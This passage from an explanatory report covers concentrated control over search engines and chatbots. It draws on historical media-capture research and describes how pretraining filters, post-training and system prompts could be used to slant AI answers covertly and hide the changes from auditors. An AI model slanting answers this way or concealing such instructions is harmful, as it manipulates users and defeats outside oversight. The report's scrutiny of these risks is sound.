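# Control over search engines and chatbots: advertising, hidden manipulation and mass propaganda

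## What are information-access systems, and who controls them?

An information-access system is a tool that people use to find or receive information. Search engines such as Google are the most familiar kind. Others include recommenders, which pick videos, posts or products for a user, and, since late 2022, AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text.

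A handful of companies run the systems that most people rely on. Each company decides what its system shows first, what it leaves out and how it words an answer, and it can often change those decisions without telling anyone. A system's controller is the person, company or government that can make these decisions. A controller can use this power to sell advertising, and could also use it to slant what hundreds of millions of people read about a product, a war or a candidate.

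### What counts as information access

*Envisioning Information Access Systems* (Shah and Bender, 2024) defines information access as a focused interaction in which a person seeks, finds and uses relevant information, with or without a system in between. Typing in the address of a familiar website is direct access, while using a search engine or browsing recommendations is access through an algorithm that has already matched, ranked or filtered the material.

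Engineers define information access more narrowly. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) describes the problem as presenting items from a repository that help to satisfy a user's need for information. The repository might be a copy of the web, a shop's catalogue or a collection of songs. The user may state the need in a query, or the system may infer it from what the user read, bought or watched before. On this view, search and recommendation are the same problem with different inputs. Chatbots fit the definition less well because they compose new text, while older systems pick from stored items. Shah and Bender still class them as a way to access information through an algorithm.

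Whether social media platforms are information-access systems is disputed. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) excludes them on the ground that their main function is to let people interact with each other. That is fair for messages between friends, but it doesn't fit TikTok well, where an algorithm chooses most of what a user watches, much of it from strangers. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults under 30 regularly get news there, up from 9% in 2020. This report counts feeds as information-access systems because they select what people see, as search engines do.

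### Lists, feeds and written answers

Suppose someone wants to know whether to take a fixed-rate mortgage. A search engine returns a ranked list of titles, each with the name of its site. The user can open a bank's page and a consumer group's page, find that their advice conflicts, and wonder about the bank's motives. But the user can't see why the bank's page came first, and in practice won't see anything on page six of the results.

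A feed selects items without the user asking for anything. Someone who watched two videos about house prices, for example, gets a third about mortgages. The user has no request to judge the result against and can't see what the system left out.

A chatbot writes a few paragraphs that may blend the bank's view with the consumer group's. The user often can't tell which source each sentence relies on, or whether a third view was left out. The user also doesn't normally see the instructions that the chatbot's operator placed before the question.

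Shah and Bender describe this as a loss of agency (how far the user steers the process) and of transparency (how far the user can see why a result appeared). Direct access offers the most of both. Search offers less, recommendations are less transparent still, and a single generated answer threatens the user's remaining ability to question the result and look for alternatives. In their example from October 2021, before chatbots were common, Google displayed a box of advice on what to do when someone has a seizure. The text came from a university's web page, where it was listed under "Do not:". Google's software had dropped those words, so the box recommended what the page warned against. Nobody intended this, but a reader who saw only the box had little chance of noticing the error.

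Their 2024 paper is also scathing about what language models can do. That part has aged badly, but the argument about comparison doesn't depend on it, because even a superb answer gives the reader only one text and nothing to compare it with. *Situating Search* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two authors, argued that reducing users' interactions with a search system can make it harder for them to check information and less likely that they'll stumble on something useful.

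Many chatbots now link to their sources, but links only help people who open them. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) analysed Americans' browsing in March 2025 and found that users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, against 15% when none did. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since summaries may appear more often for questions that a sentence or two can answer. Users can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, which a printed list never allowed, but those questions go to the same system, under the same controller.

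Written answers haven't replaced lists of results. Iannelli (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, concludes that conversational AI adds a layer to search, answering brief questions immediately, while more demanding ones become part of a longer search.

### Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda and censorship

Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's beliefs or choices, as when a friend explains why the town should build a new school. Philosophers often reserve the word for open argument, but here it also includes hidden attempts.

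Manipulation is influence that works because its target does not notice it or its purpose. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) call it hidden influence and set three conditions. The manipulator acts on purpose, the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by trying, and the influence exploits a weakness in how people decide, such as a fear, a desire or a mental shortcut. In their example, a person who wants a partner to clean the house falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit. A manipulator can also work without lying, by playing on guilt or framing true facts to favor one conclusion.

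Coercion differs from manipulation because the victim of a threat knows about it. Some nudges (changes to the setting in which people choose) are manipulative and others are not. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps a shopper think. They are less sure about a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, because this influences diners who don't notice it. They add that a good enough result might justify it.

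A search page resembles the cafeteria in that every ranked list has a top, and whatever is there tends to get more attention. The ranking becomes manipulation only when a controller arranges it to move users towards something and counts on them not noticing. Outsiders can often measure the order but can seldom see the reason for it, so intent is the hardest of the three conditions to establish.

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make choices that are really their own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply, objects that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof. The objection seems right, but it concerns only how much harm hidden influence does and doesn't challenge the description of hidden influence.

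Propaganda is organised communication meant to win public support for a political actor or cause. For example, a state television channel might open every evening bulletin with the president's achievements. Viewers may know that this is propaganda, so propaganda is not necessarily manipulation, but it often works better when its source is hidden.

Censorship means withholding information so that the public cannot find it, as when a town council orders its library to take a novel off the shelves. The format of an information-access system affects how easily readers can detect censorship. A reader who suspects that a search engine has removed a page can run the same query on a rival engine and compare the lists. An omission from a chatbot's answer is harder to notice, because a paragraph can read just as smoothly with a fact missing.

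### How many people use these systems, and how few companies run them

About 1.2 billion people a week were using ChatGPT in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). That is a third more than the 900 million reported for February in Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026).

Google's position in search is stronger than ChatGPT's among chatbots. Searchlab, citing the web analytics company Statcounter, puts Google's share of search at 91.05% worldwide in October 2026. Google's share is smaller in the United States, where Search Engine Journal puts it at 84.13% and Microsoft's Bing at 10.52%.

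A chatbot's market share depends heavily on what one counts. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) counts visits to the websites of the seven largest chatbots. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports shares estimated by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which match the firm's counts of monthly users. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts the times a chatbot sent someone to another website.

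| Measure | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Monthly users, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Referrals to websites, April 2026 | 76.85% | 9% | not given | Statcounter |

ChatGPT leads on every measure, but its share of web traffic to generative AI fell from roughly 76% to 53% within a year, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026).

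Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Google's share alone gives worldwide search a score of about 8,300. Momentic's market-share figures give chatbots a score of about 4,000, which is far below search but more than twice the US threshold.

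Treating search engines and chatbots as separate markets also understates how concentrated control is, because Google is large in both. Its search engine now places short written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its lists of results, and these don't count as chatbot visits. Colorlib (2026) puts the number of AI Overviews users at 2.5 billion. If that is roughly right, Google probably has more readers for its machine-written answers than any other company, and many of those readers never set out to consult an AI.

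Far fewer people use AI tools for news than for looking things up in general. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, cites weekly use of AI search tools by 24% of the population, and by 40% of those aged 18 to 24, as evidence of a shift away from news outlets. But those figures cover searches on any subject, from recipes to tax rules, so they don't show how many people ask political questions. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey across 48 markets, found that 7% of people used chatbots for news each week, and 15% of those under 25.

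The same gap appears in the use of chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults, taken from 12 to 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8%, or about one chatbot user in six, said that they were using them for information about the elections. By comparison, 42% of users in an earlier Pew survey said that they search for information with chatbots, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

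Eight per cent of American adults is still about 20 million people, and far fewer votes decide close elections. The survey may also miss some exposure, because people who read an AI summary above their Google results may not think of that as asking a chatbot. Even so, the figure is evidence against the idea that most voters already get their opinions from chatbots.

### Who has the final say

Several parties can shape a chatbot's answers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the developer, which chooses the training text and trains the model, from the provider, which offers it to the public. They are often the same company, but a bank or a newspaper can also rent a model from its developer and offer it under its own name. Both then have some control over what customers read. Governments can also give orders to either.

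Very few people or organizations have formal control over the companies themselves. According to the annual report of Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a little over half of the votes at the end of 2024, through shares that carry ten votes each. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's board since a restructuring in October 2025 and can replace its directors.

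Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, and they choose their own successors. The trust's power has no end date, although amendments can change it.

Founders and nonprofits tend to defend such arrangements as protection against investors who want quick profits. They do offer some protection. As long as Google's founders, Page and Brin, vote together, Alphabet's other shareholders cannot outvote them to force more advertising into Google's results. But those shareholders also cannot outvote them to stop a founder's political meddling.

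A controller can use this position in three main ways. It can earn revenue by selling places in a list or beside an answer, as OpenAI now does in ChatGPT. It can covertly influence what people buy or believe, for itself or for a client. And where a government owns the system, or can intimidate the company that does, it can use the system to spread state propaganda and leave out whatever contradicts it. In practice these uses overlap. An unlabelled paid recommendation, for example, brings in revenue because its influence is hidden.

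## What happened when earlier mass media came under the control of a few?

The telegraph, radio and television each gave a few people a lot of power over information, and some of them used it for politics. These cases are old enough to have left election results, court files and, in Peru, a bribe-payer's own accounts, which economists have used to estimate how much difference control of a medium made.

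### Private owners

In the United States in the 1870s, Western Union carried most long-distance telegrams. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, sent its reports over Western Union's wires and supplied much of the national news in local papers. In the 1876 presidential election, the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won more votes than the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, but both parties claimed Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina. A commission set up by Congress voted eight to seven to give Hayes every disputed elector.

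The law professor Tim Wu tells the story in *The Master Switch* (2010) as an early lesson about monopoly. Hayes was a close friend of William Henry Smith, a senior figure at the AP, and the telegraph industry had been close to the Republican Party since the Civil War. The AP's coverage favored Hayes so openly that Democrats called it the "Hayesociated Press". According to Wu, Western Union also let Hayes's side see telegrams sent by Tilden's side.

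Nobody has measured how many votes this won, and bribery may have mattered more. Each disputed state had a board that could throw out a county's votes because of fraud or violence. American Heritage describes Republican emissaries traveling south with bags of money for the officials who counted the votes. The Democrats tried to bribe the boards too, which the public learned a few years later when someone leaked copies of telegrams from Western Union's files to the press. Western Union could keep copies of everyone's messages, and this may have been the more dangerous part of its power.

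Silvio Berlusconi's television in Italy is much better documented. In the early 1980s Italian law allowed private channels to broadcast only locally, so Berlusconi and his competitors had nominally separate local stations show the same programs at the same time. In 1984 prosecutors demanded that his network, later called Mediaset, disconnect its transmitters. The government of Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, responded with an emergency decree that legalized the practice. By the end of 1990 Mediaset reached 98% of Italians. Berlusconi founded a party, Forza Italia, in December 1993, won the election three months later and became prime minister.

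Finding that Mediaset's viewers voted for Berlusconi would prove little, since people who liked him may have preferred his channels. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, got around this with the help of Italy's hills. Hills weaken a television signal, so of two neighboring towns at the same distance from a transmitter, one may get a clear picture and the other mostly noise. The researchers took the location, height, power and frequency of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset operated in 1985 and used engineering software to predict the signal in each town. They then calculated how strong the signal would have been with no hills in the way. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

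vote share = a + b × actual signal + c × signal without hills + d × other local traits + error

The "signal without hills" term accounts for how near a town was to powerful transmitters, which might be related to its wealth or size. b then reflects only chance differences in the terrain between the town and the transmitter. Terrain can also affect a town's economy, so the researchers controlled for it separately and compared towns within the same small area. They also checked that signal strength was unrelated to how towns had voted in the past. The result is an estimate of how access to a channel affects a whole town, including people who never watch.

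Towns with early access to Mediaset gave Forza Italia about 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and the gap lasted for five elections, until 2008. The effect came from only a few extra years of access, since nearly everyone could watch by 1990. The result is strange because Mediaset offered early viewers soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, but no news until 1991.

Durante and colleagues offer two explanations. People who had early access before the age of 10 scored worse on adult tests of literacy and numeracy and took less interest in politics, and Berlusconi's simple language appealed to such voters. Those who were 55 or older had grown attached to the channels and went on to watch their news, which was biased towards him. In both groups the effect on voting was close to 10 points. The explanation for the children is harder to establish than the overall effect, because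 many steps separate watching cartoons from voting. There is also little sign that Berlusconi planned this. By his own account he did not intend to enter politics until 1992 or 1993, and in 2013 early access benefited a different populist party, the Five Star Movement.

Once Berlusconi was in office, his influence extended to the public broadcaster, RAI. *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (Durante and Knight, 2012) found that news on public television moved to the right after his coalition won the 2001 election. Some left-leaning viewers avoided part of this change by switching from the main public channel to another public channel that the left still controlled. Broadcasters can also slant the news by leaving stories out. *Panem et circenses* uses more than 20,000 hours of television transcripts to examine the removal of political news from public television during the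 financial crisis of 2011.

For ten years between 1994 and 2011, Berlusconi controlled six of Italy's seven national channels, three as owner and three as prime minister (Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso 2015). Italy then switched from analog to digital television, region by region, which gave viewers about ten times as many free channels. Because the deadlines differed, Barone and colleagues could compare places that had switched with places that hadn't. The switch reduced the vote share of Berlusconi's coalition by between 5.5 and 7.5 percentage points. Some of that loss may have come from viewers watching films instead of the news, rather than from hearing other opinions. Still, the loss from ending this near-monopoly was several times the effect of early access to Mediaset.

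In the United States, Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative 24-hour news channel, in October 1996. Neighboring towns got it in different years, depending partly on when their cable companies signed contracts. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News by 2000 than in towns that did not. The towns that got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans before it arrived. The difference amounts to about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida.

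A channel that changes a town's overall vote only slightly can have a larger effect on the people who watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News convinced 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. The estimate rises to 11 to 28% when viewers include only people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels.

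However, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places the earlier study treated as having no access to Fox News did have it. With better data, the estimated effect on the 2000 vote shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points.

By 2008 almost every cable company carried Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu used another source of chance variation, the channel's number. People watch a channel more at number 25 than at number 65, and the number depended mostly on when a local system had a free slot. A typical difference in position added about two and a half minutes of Fox News a week. Among the people who watched more for this reason, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. The same extra time with MSNBC, a rival channel that later turned liberal, had no clear effect.

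Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose news they agree with and their views shift towards what they watch. According to the model, removing Fox News would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as the channel's audience grew and its slant increased. The 2008 figure deserves some caution because it can't be checked against a real election without Fox News, and it depends on how strongly the model makes viewing habits and opinions reinforce each other. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the swings were larger than the researchers had expected.

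By the model's estimates, Fox News was well to the right of the position that would have attracted the most viewers, so its managers either misjudged their audience or wanted something besides ratings. The model also implies that the cable news channels could have influenced elections substantially more if fewer owners had controlled them.

When Sinclair Broadcast Group buys a local television station, viewers can easily miss its influence, because the news can change while the channel and the local weather report stay the same. In July 2025 Sinclair (2025) counted 180 stations in 82 markets. The company makes "must-run" segments centrally and requires its stations to air them. Boise State Public Radio (2017), citing the Washington Post, reported that must-run stories in the autumn of 2016 reflected poorly on Hillary Clinton, while stories about Donald Trump were largely sympathetic or neutral.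 Politico reported that Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, had boasted of a deal that gave Sinclair access to the campaign in return for better coverage, but Sinclair denied it.

Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, studied a purchase that Sinclair completed in September 2017, which included ten stations with their own news programs. They compared these stations' transcripts with those of competitors in the same cities, which had the same local events to report. After the purchase, the share of time spent on national politics rose by about 3 percentage points, an increase of about a quarter, and most of that time came from coverage of local politics. The stations' wording also moved to the right, towards phrases typical of Republicans in Congress. This shift was about one standard deviation across all stations, which is roughly how far a typical station is from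 the average.

Sinclair was not responding to viewer demand. Ratings at the stations it had just bought dipped slightly, if they changed at all, and the stations it already owned had audiences about one percentage point smaller than their competitors'. Martin and McCrain think Sinclair accepted losing viewers because making one political segment for many cities is cheap.

Their study covers ten stations over a few months, so it could not show whether other big owners do the same. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examined 216 purchases by the three largest owners. Local coverage fell by around 10% at stations bought by Sinclair, rose by a similar amount at those bought by Nexstar, and didn't change at those bought by Gray. So an owner's size alone doesn't predict what it will do. Audiences barely reacted to these changes, which leaves an owner with political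 aims fairly free to pursue them.

Martin and colleagues found that Sinclair's changes had no measurable effect on how much people knew about their members of Congress. They attribute this to federal rules that generally limit an owner to one of the four main stations in a city, so most residents were watching something else. Other research they cite found that the changes did affect votes for president.

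### Governments

German radio is the closest thing to a controlled test, because the Nazis' opponents controlled it first and then the Nazis did. Until 1929 it broadcast mostly music, plays and lectures. The democratic Weimar government then added political news slanted in its own favor and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. Five weeks later Germany held its last election with any real competition.

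In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used predicted signal strength and these two changes in content to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote. While the government kept the Nazis off the air, their vote grew more slowly in places with radio. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. By the March 1933 election, the effect had reversed. Without radio from that January on, the Nazis would have won an estimated 41.0% instead of 43.9%, a difference of about a quarter of their gain since the November election.

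During those five weeks, the government also suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis violently attacked Social Democratic meetings. Comparing places with and without radio cancels out whatever affected the whole country equally, but it can't rule out that terror was worse in places with good reception. Some historians doubt that propaganda added much. One of them, Zimmermann, argued that later generations were too ready to believe Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. The estimates also don't support Goebbels's claim that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Hitler became chancellor through a deal among conservative politicians, when his party had no access to radio.

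The effect of Nazi radio depended on an area's history of anti-Semitism. Where that history was long, radio increased the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after neighbors had denounced them, and the number of anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Adena and colleagues used attacks on Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 as one sign of this history. In areas that had a sizable Jewish community but no such history, radio reduced both numbers. The researchers conclude that the broadcasts must have changed some listeners' minds and moved some away from the regime. If the broadcasts had only told people that nobody would punish them for denouncing a Jew, they could not have reduced denunciations anywhere.

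Sixty years later, in Rwanda, a private radio station became the voice of a government that was committing genocide. Members of Hutu Power, an extremist movement within the Hutu majority, set up Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. When extremists seized the government after the president's assassination in April 1994, RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and made clear that killers would not be punished. At least 500,000 Tutsis had died by the end of July. Listeners considered RTLM a credible news source and were suspicious of the official station, Radio Rwanda. On the morning after the assassination, RTLM reported what was happening while Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music.

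Rwanda's hills left gaps in the coverage of the radio station RTLM, and Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used these gaps to compare villages. He measured violence by the number of people prosecuted for crimes during the genocide, about 77,000 for organized militia violence and 432,000 for other attacks. A one-standard-deviation increase in a village's RTLM coverage was associated with 12 to 13% more participants. Coverage by another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference. He attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

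Most of RTLM's effect on the militias was indirect. About 6,000 militia members took part because their own village received the station, and about 16,000 because neighboring villages did. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes this to the broadcasts winning over a few local leaders, who then recruited in person in surrounding villages.

Two political scientists have questioned how much RTLM mattered. Scott Straus interviewed perpetrators and concluded in 2007 that the station directly set off only a limited number of attacks, but that it also influenced some key people, helped elites coordinate and reinforced what local leaders were already telling people. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) notes that Straus thought the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, a claim that comparing villages cannot disprove. Gordon Danning objected in 2018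 that studies based on who could receive a signal tend to ignore other kinds of evidence, which he thought made a large effect in Rwanda unlikely.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott agree on a good deal. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that radio accounts for 10% of the participants, which leaves 90% to other causes, and both describe radio as working through a small number of local organizers. Danning's objection is harder to answer, because if the software misjudges who could hear RTLM, the figure of 51,000 may be badly wrong.

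In Peru the government controlled privately owned television by paying the owners. This is an example of media capture, the control of nominally independent media through payment, ownership or pressure. During the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and media owners while the country still held elections. He kept evidence, including signed contracts and videotapes of people taking the money.

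*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses this evidence to compare the bribes Montesinos paid. The owner of a television channel typically got about a hundred times as much as a politician, and a politician got somewhat more than a judge. One channel cost five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. McMillan and Zoido infer that Montesinos feared television more than any other check on his power.

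Channels were also expensive because a rich owner will not sell as cheaply as a judge on a modest salary. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so he could replace a politician who asked for too much. But a single channel that broadcast the truth could undo what he had bought from the others, so each owner could demand more. Economic models of media capture also predict a higher cost when there are more outlets to silence.

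Montesinos didn't bribe Canal N, a cable news channel with few subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him paying an opposition congressman to change sides. Other channels then showed the video, and Fujimori's government fell within about two months. The government was already weak after a disputed election and large protests, so the video was probably not the only cause.

In Russia in 1999, the government also controlled every national television channel except one, but that one was big. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV, which belonged to the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky. In that December's parliamentary election, it favored opposition parties.

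*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared places with and without NTV's signal. Access to the channel cut the vote for the main pro-government party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the major opposition parties by 6.3 points and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

These effects are much larger than those of Fox News in 2000. One likely reason is that NTV offered viewers something no other national channel did, while Americans had several other news channels. Russia's parties were also new, so fewer voters had firm loyalties. The government evidently thought NTV mattered. In April 2001 Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over the channel.

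### From broadcasters to chatbots

The effects in these cases were largest where people had few alternatives, as in Russia and in Italy before digital television. That is a reason to worry about Google's share of about nine-tenths of all searches. The cases give less support to the idea that media control alone brings someone to power. Hitler and Fujimori already held office when they took control of broadcasting or bought it. Berlusconi is the main exception, but the measured effect of his early broadcasts was about one point.

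Outsiders can check what a broadcaster says more easily than what a chatbot says. A broadcast is public, and anyone can record it. Martin and McCrain worked with 7.4 million transcript segments, and in 2018 the website Deadspin embarrassed Sinclair by editing together clips of its news anchors reading the same script. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader. Outsiders can ask the chatbot test questions, but they can't see what it told everyone else.

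A broadcaster has to send the same program to everyone within range, which is why Nazi radio lost the Nazis support in some towns and gained them support in others. Whoever controls a chatbot could, in principle, have it make an argument only to people who are likely to accept it. The company would often know who they are, because people tell chatbots about their work, worries and opinions. A chatbot company can both read its customers' messages, as Western Union could, and write the news they receive, as the AP could.

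Controlling a broadcaster requires many people to cooperate. Some experienced anchors resigned after Sinclair took over their stations, and Montesinos had to keep paying channel owners who knew what he was doing. Changing a chatbot's instructions may take only a few employees, so fewer people could refuse or talk to a reporter.

On the other hand, people don't leave a chatbot on all evening as they might a television. Chatbots mostly discuss politics when someone asks, and few Americans asked one about the 2026 midterm elections. Users can also ask for the best argument on the other side, which television viewers couldn't do.

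The effects of chatbots are also harder to measure. Hills blocked Mediaset's signal from some towns, so researchers could compare them with similar towns that received it. Chatbots reached most places with an internet connection at about the same time, so there are few such comparisons to make. Researchers can run experiments with search rankings, feeds and chatbots, but most last only minutes or weeks. They could miss effects that take years, such as Mediaset's effect on votes for Berlusconi, who first ran in 1994, nine years after the early towns had all received the signal.

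## At which points can the controller of an AI system change its answers?

When someone asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal, a company has already chosen the text that the model learned from, trained the model to answer in a certain way and written hidden instructions for it. The company's software may also pick web pages for the model to read, look up stored information about the user and run the finished answer through a filter. A controller could change the answer at any of these points. Some changes take months and a lot of money, while others can be made in a minute.

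Companies built many of these controls for safety. Alignment usually means methods that make an AI model behave as people intend, for example by declining to explain how to build a bomb. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that these methods serve whoever sets the goals. Training that teaches a model to withhold bomb instructions can also teach it to withhold a historical fact or a political opinion. They worry about the companies that train models, which can act directly, and about governments, which mostly act through law. China, for example, requires AI answers to uphold "core socialist values".

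Every form of alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see the decision or contest it. They then compare three layers of control:

| | Pretraining data | Post-training | Controls on the running system |
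|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining process | The model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned) | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

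These ratings are judgments, not measurements. "Superficial" describes only the effect on the model, and a slanted answer about abortion is just as bad for the reader when it comes from a superficial change.

### Pretraining data

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Developers always filter this text. They remove duplicates, personal data and pornography by blocking websites, searching for certain words or having another model judge each page. Only people with access to the developer's training process can change these filters.

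A controller could use the same filters to remove websites that argue for one side of the abortion debate. Some developers filter political content openly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes screening Russian state propaganda out of a multilingual model's training data, partly by blocking known sources of disinformation. The developers argued that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics, so unfiltered Russian text would teach the model a one-sided picture.

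Filtering training data works best on narrow facts. If the filter removes every page about a massacre, the model can't describe it unless later training or a web search supplies the information. Arguments about abortion are much harder to filter because they appear in court rulings, sermons, novels and millions of online comments. A controller could still change the balance of those arguments, but would have to train a new model from scratch and wait months for the result.

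The political balance of the training text does seem to matter. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three models whose data is public and used other AI models to sort it by political leaning. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, but there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the balance of views in the text closely matched the models' positions, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the text caused the positions, but most of the models already showed them after pretraining, before any other training.

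What a model learns at this stage may also be hard to remove. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, then put the same questions in 30 everyday settings. One model always picked the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and still picked it in 93% of the settings, such as choosing a picture for a birthday invitation. Its preference for the number 42 mostly disappeared when the number was for something like a raffle ticket.

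In a model whose training stages are all public, most of the lasting preferences were present after pretraining, and later stages added mainly fragile ones. Further training to remove the preferences reduced the fragile kind by 10.3 percentage points and the lasting kind by 4.5. The lasting kind was rarer to begin with, so the difference in how hard the two are to remove may be smaller than it looks. A preference about butterflies is also very different from a position on abortion, so these results may not apply to political topics.

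Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because most companies don't publish their training text. Outsiders can look for strange gaps in a model's knowledge, but they can't tell from a gap who caused it.

### Post-training

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that 13,000 such pairs, or even 1,000, can teach a model to follow instructions on subjects the examples never covered. Next, the model writes several answers to each new question, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers the second model scores highly.

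A controller could hire raters who oppose abortion, or tell raters to mark down any answer that defends it. It could add examples in which the correct response to a question about abortion is to decline. It could also rewrite the guidelines that define a good answer. Some developers have an AI model apply these guidelines in place of human raters, so a new rule doesn't require thousands of human judgments.

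Companies also use this stage to reduce political slant. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* says the company rewards Claude during training for treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor, and includes the same instruction in its system prompts. A company could use the same process to favor one viewpoint over another.

Post-training requires the model's weights, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. But developers can repeat it for each release, which costs far less than training a new model from scratch. A change made this way affects every conversation, wherever the model runs, until someone removes it with further training.

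Post-training can change a model's answers a great deal. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training. The models were given descriptions of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Each conflict was also presented with the countries' roles swapped, to separate a preference for a country from a view of what it had done. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral about China. Afterwards, its odds of siding with China were about 18 to 1. When it was told to answer as neutrally as possible, more than half of the preference remained.

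All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. This pattern is suggestive, but chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly in China's favor.

Bladon and Bent conclude that this kind of bias starts in post-training. This seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, but one study covered foreign countries and the other domestic policy. Bladon and Bent also concede that a model may have preferences before post-training that their multiple-choice test doesn't detect. Pretraining and post-training probably both matter. If a company ignores abortion in post-training, its model's answers on the subject may lean the same way as the pretraining text, but a company that cares about the subject can train its model to answer differently.

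If developers release both versions of a model, outsiders can make the same comparison Bladon and Bent made. For ChatGPT or Claude, outsiders can only compare one release with the next.

### System prompts and filters

A system prompt comes before the user's question and can instruct the model, for example, to answer as a Christian who believes that the Bible is true. Adding such a sentence takes almost no effort and can affect the next conversation. A controller who fears discovery can delete it just as quickly, which restores the old behavior and removes the evidence.

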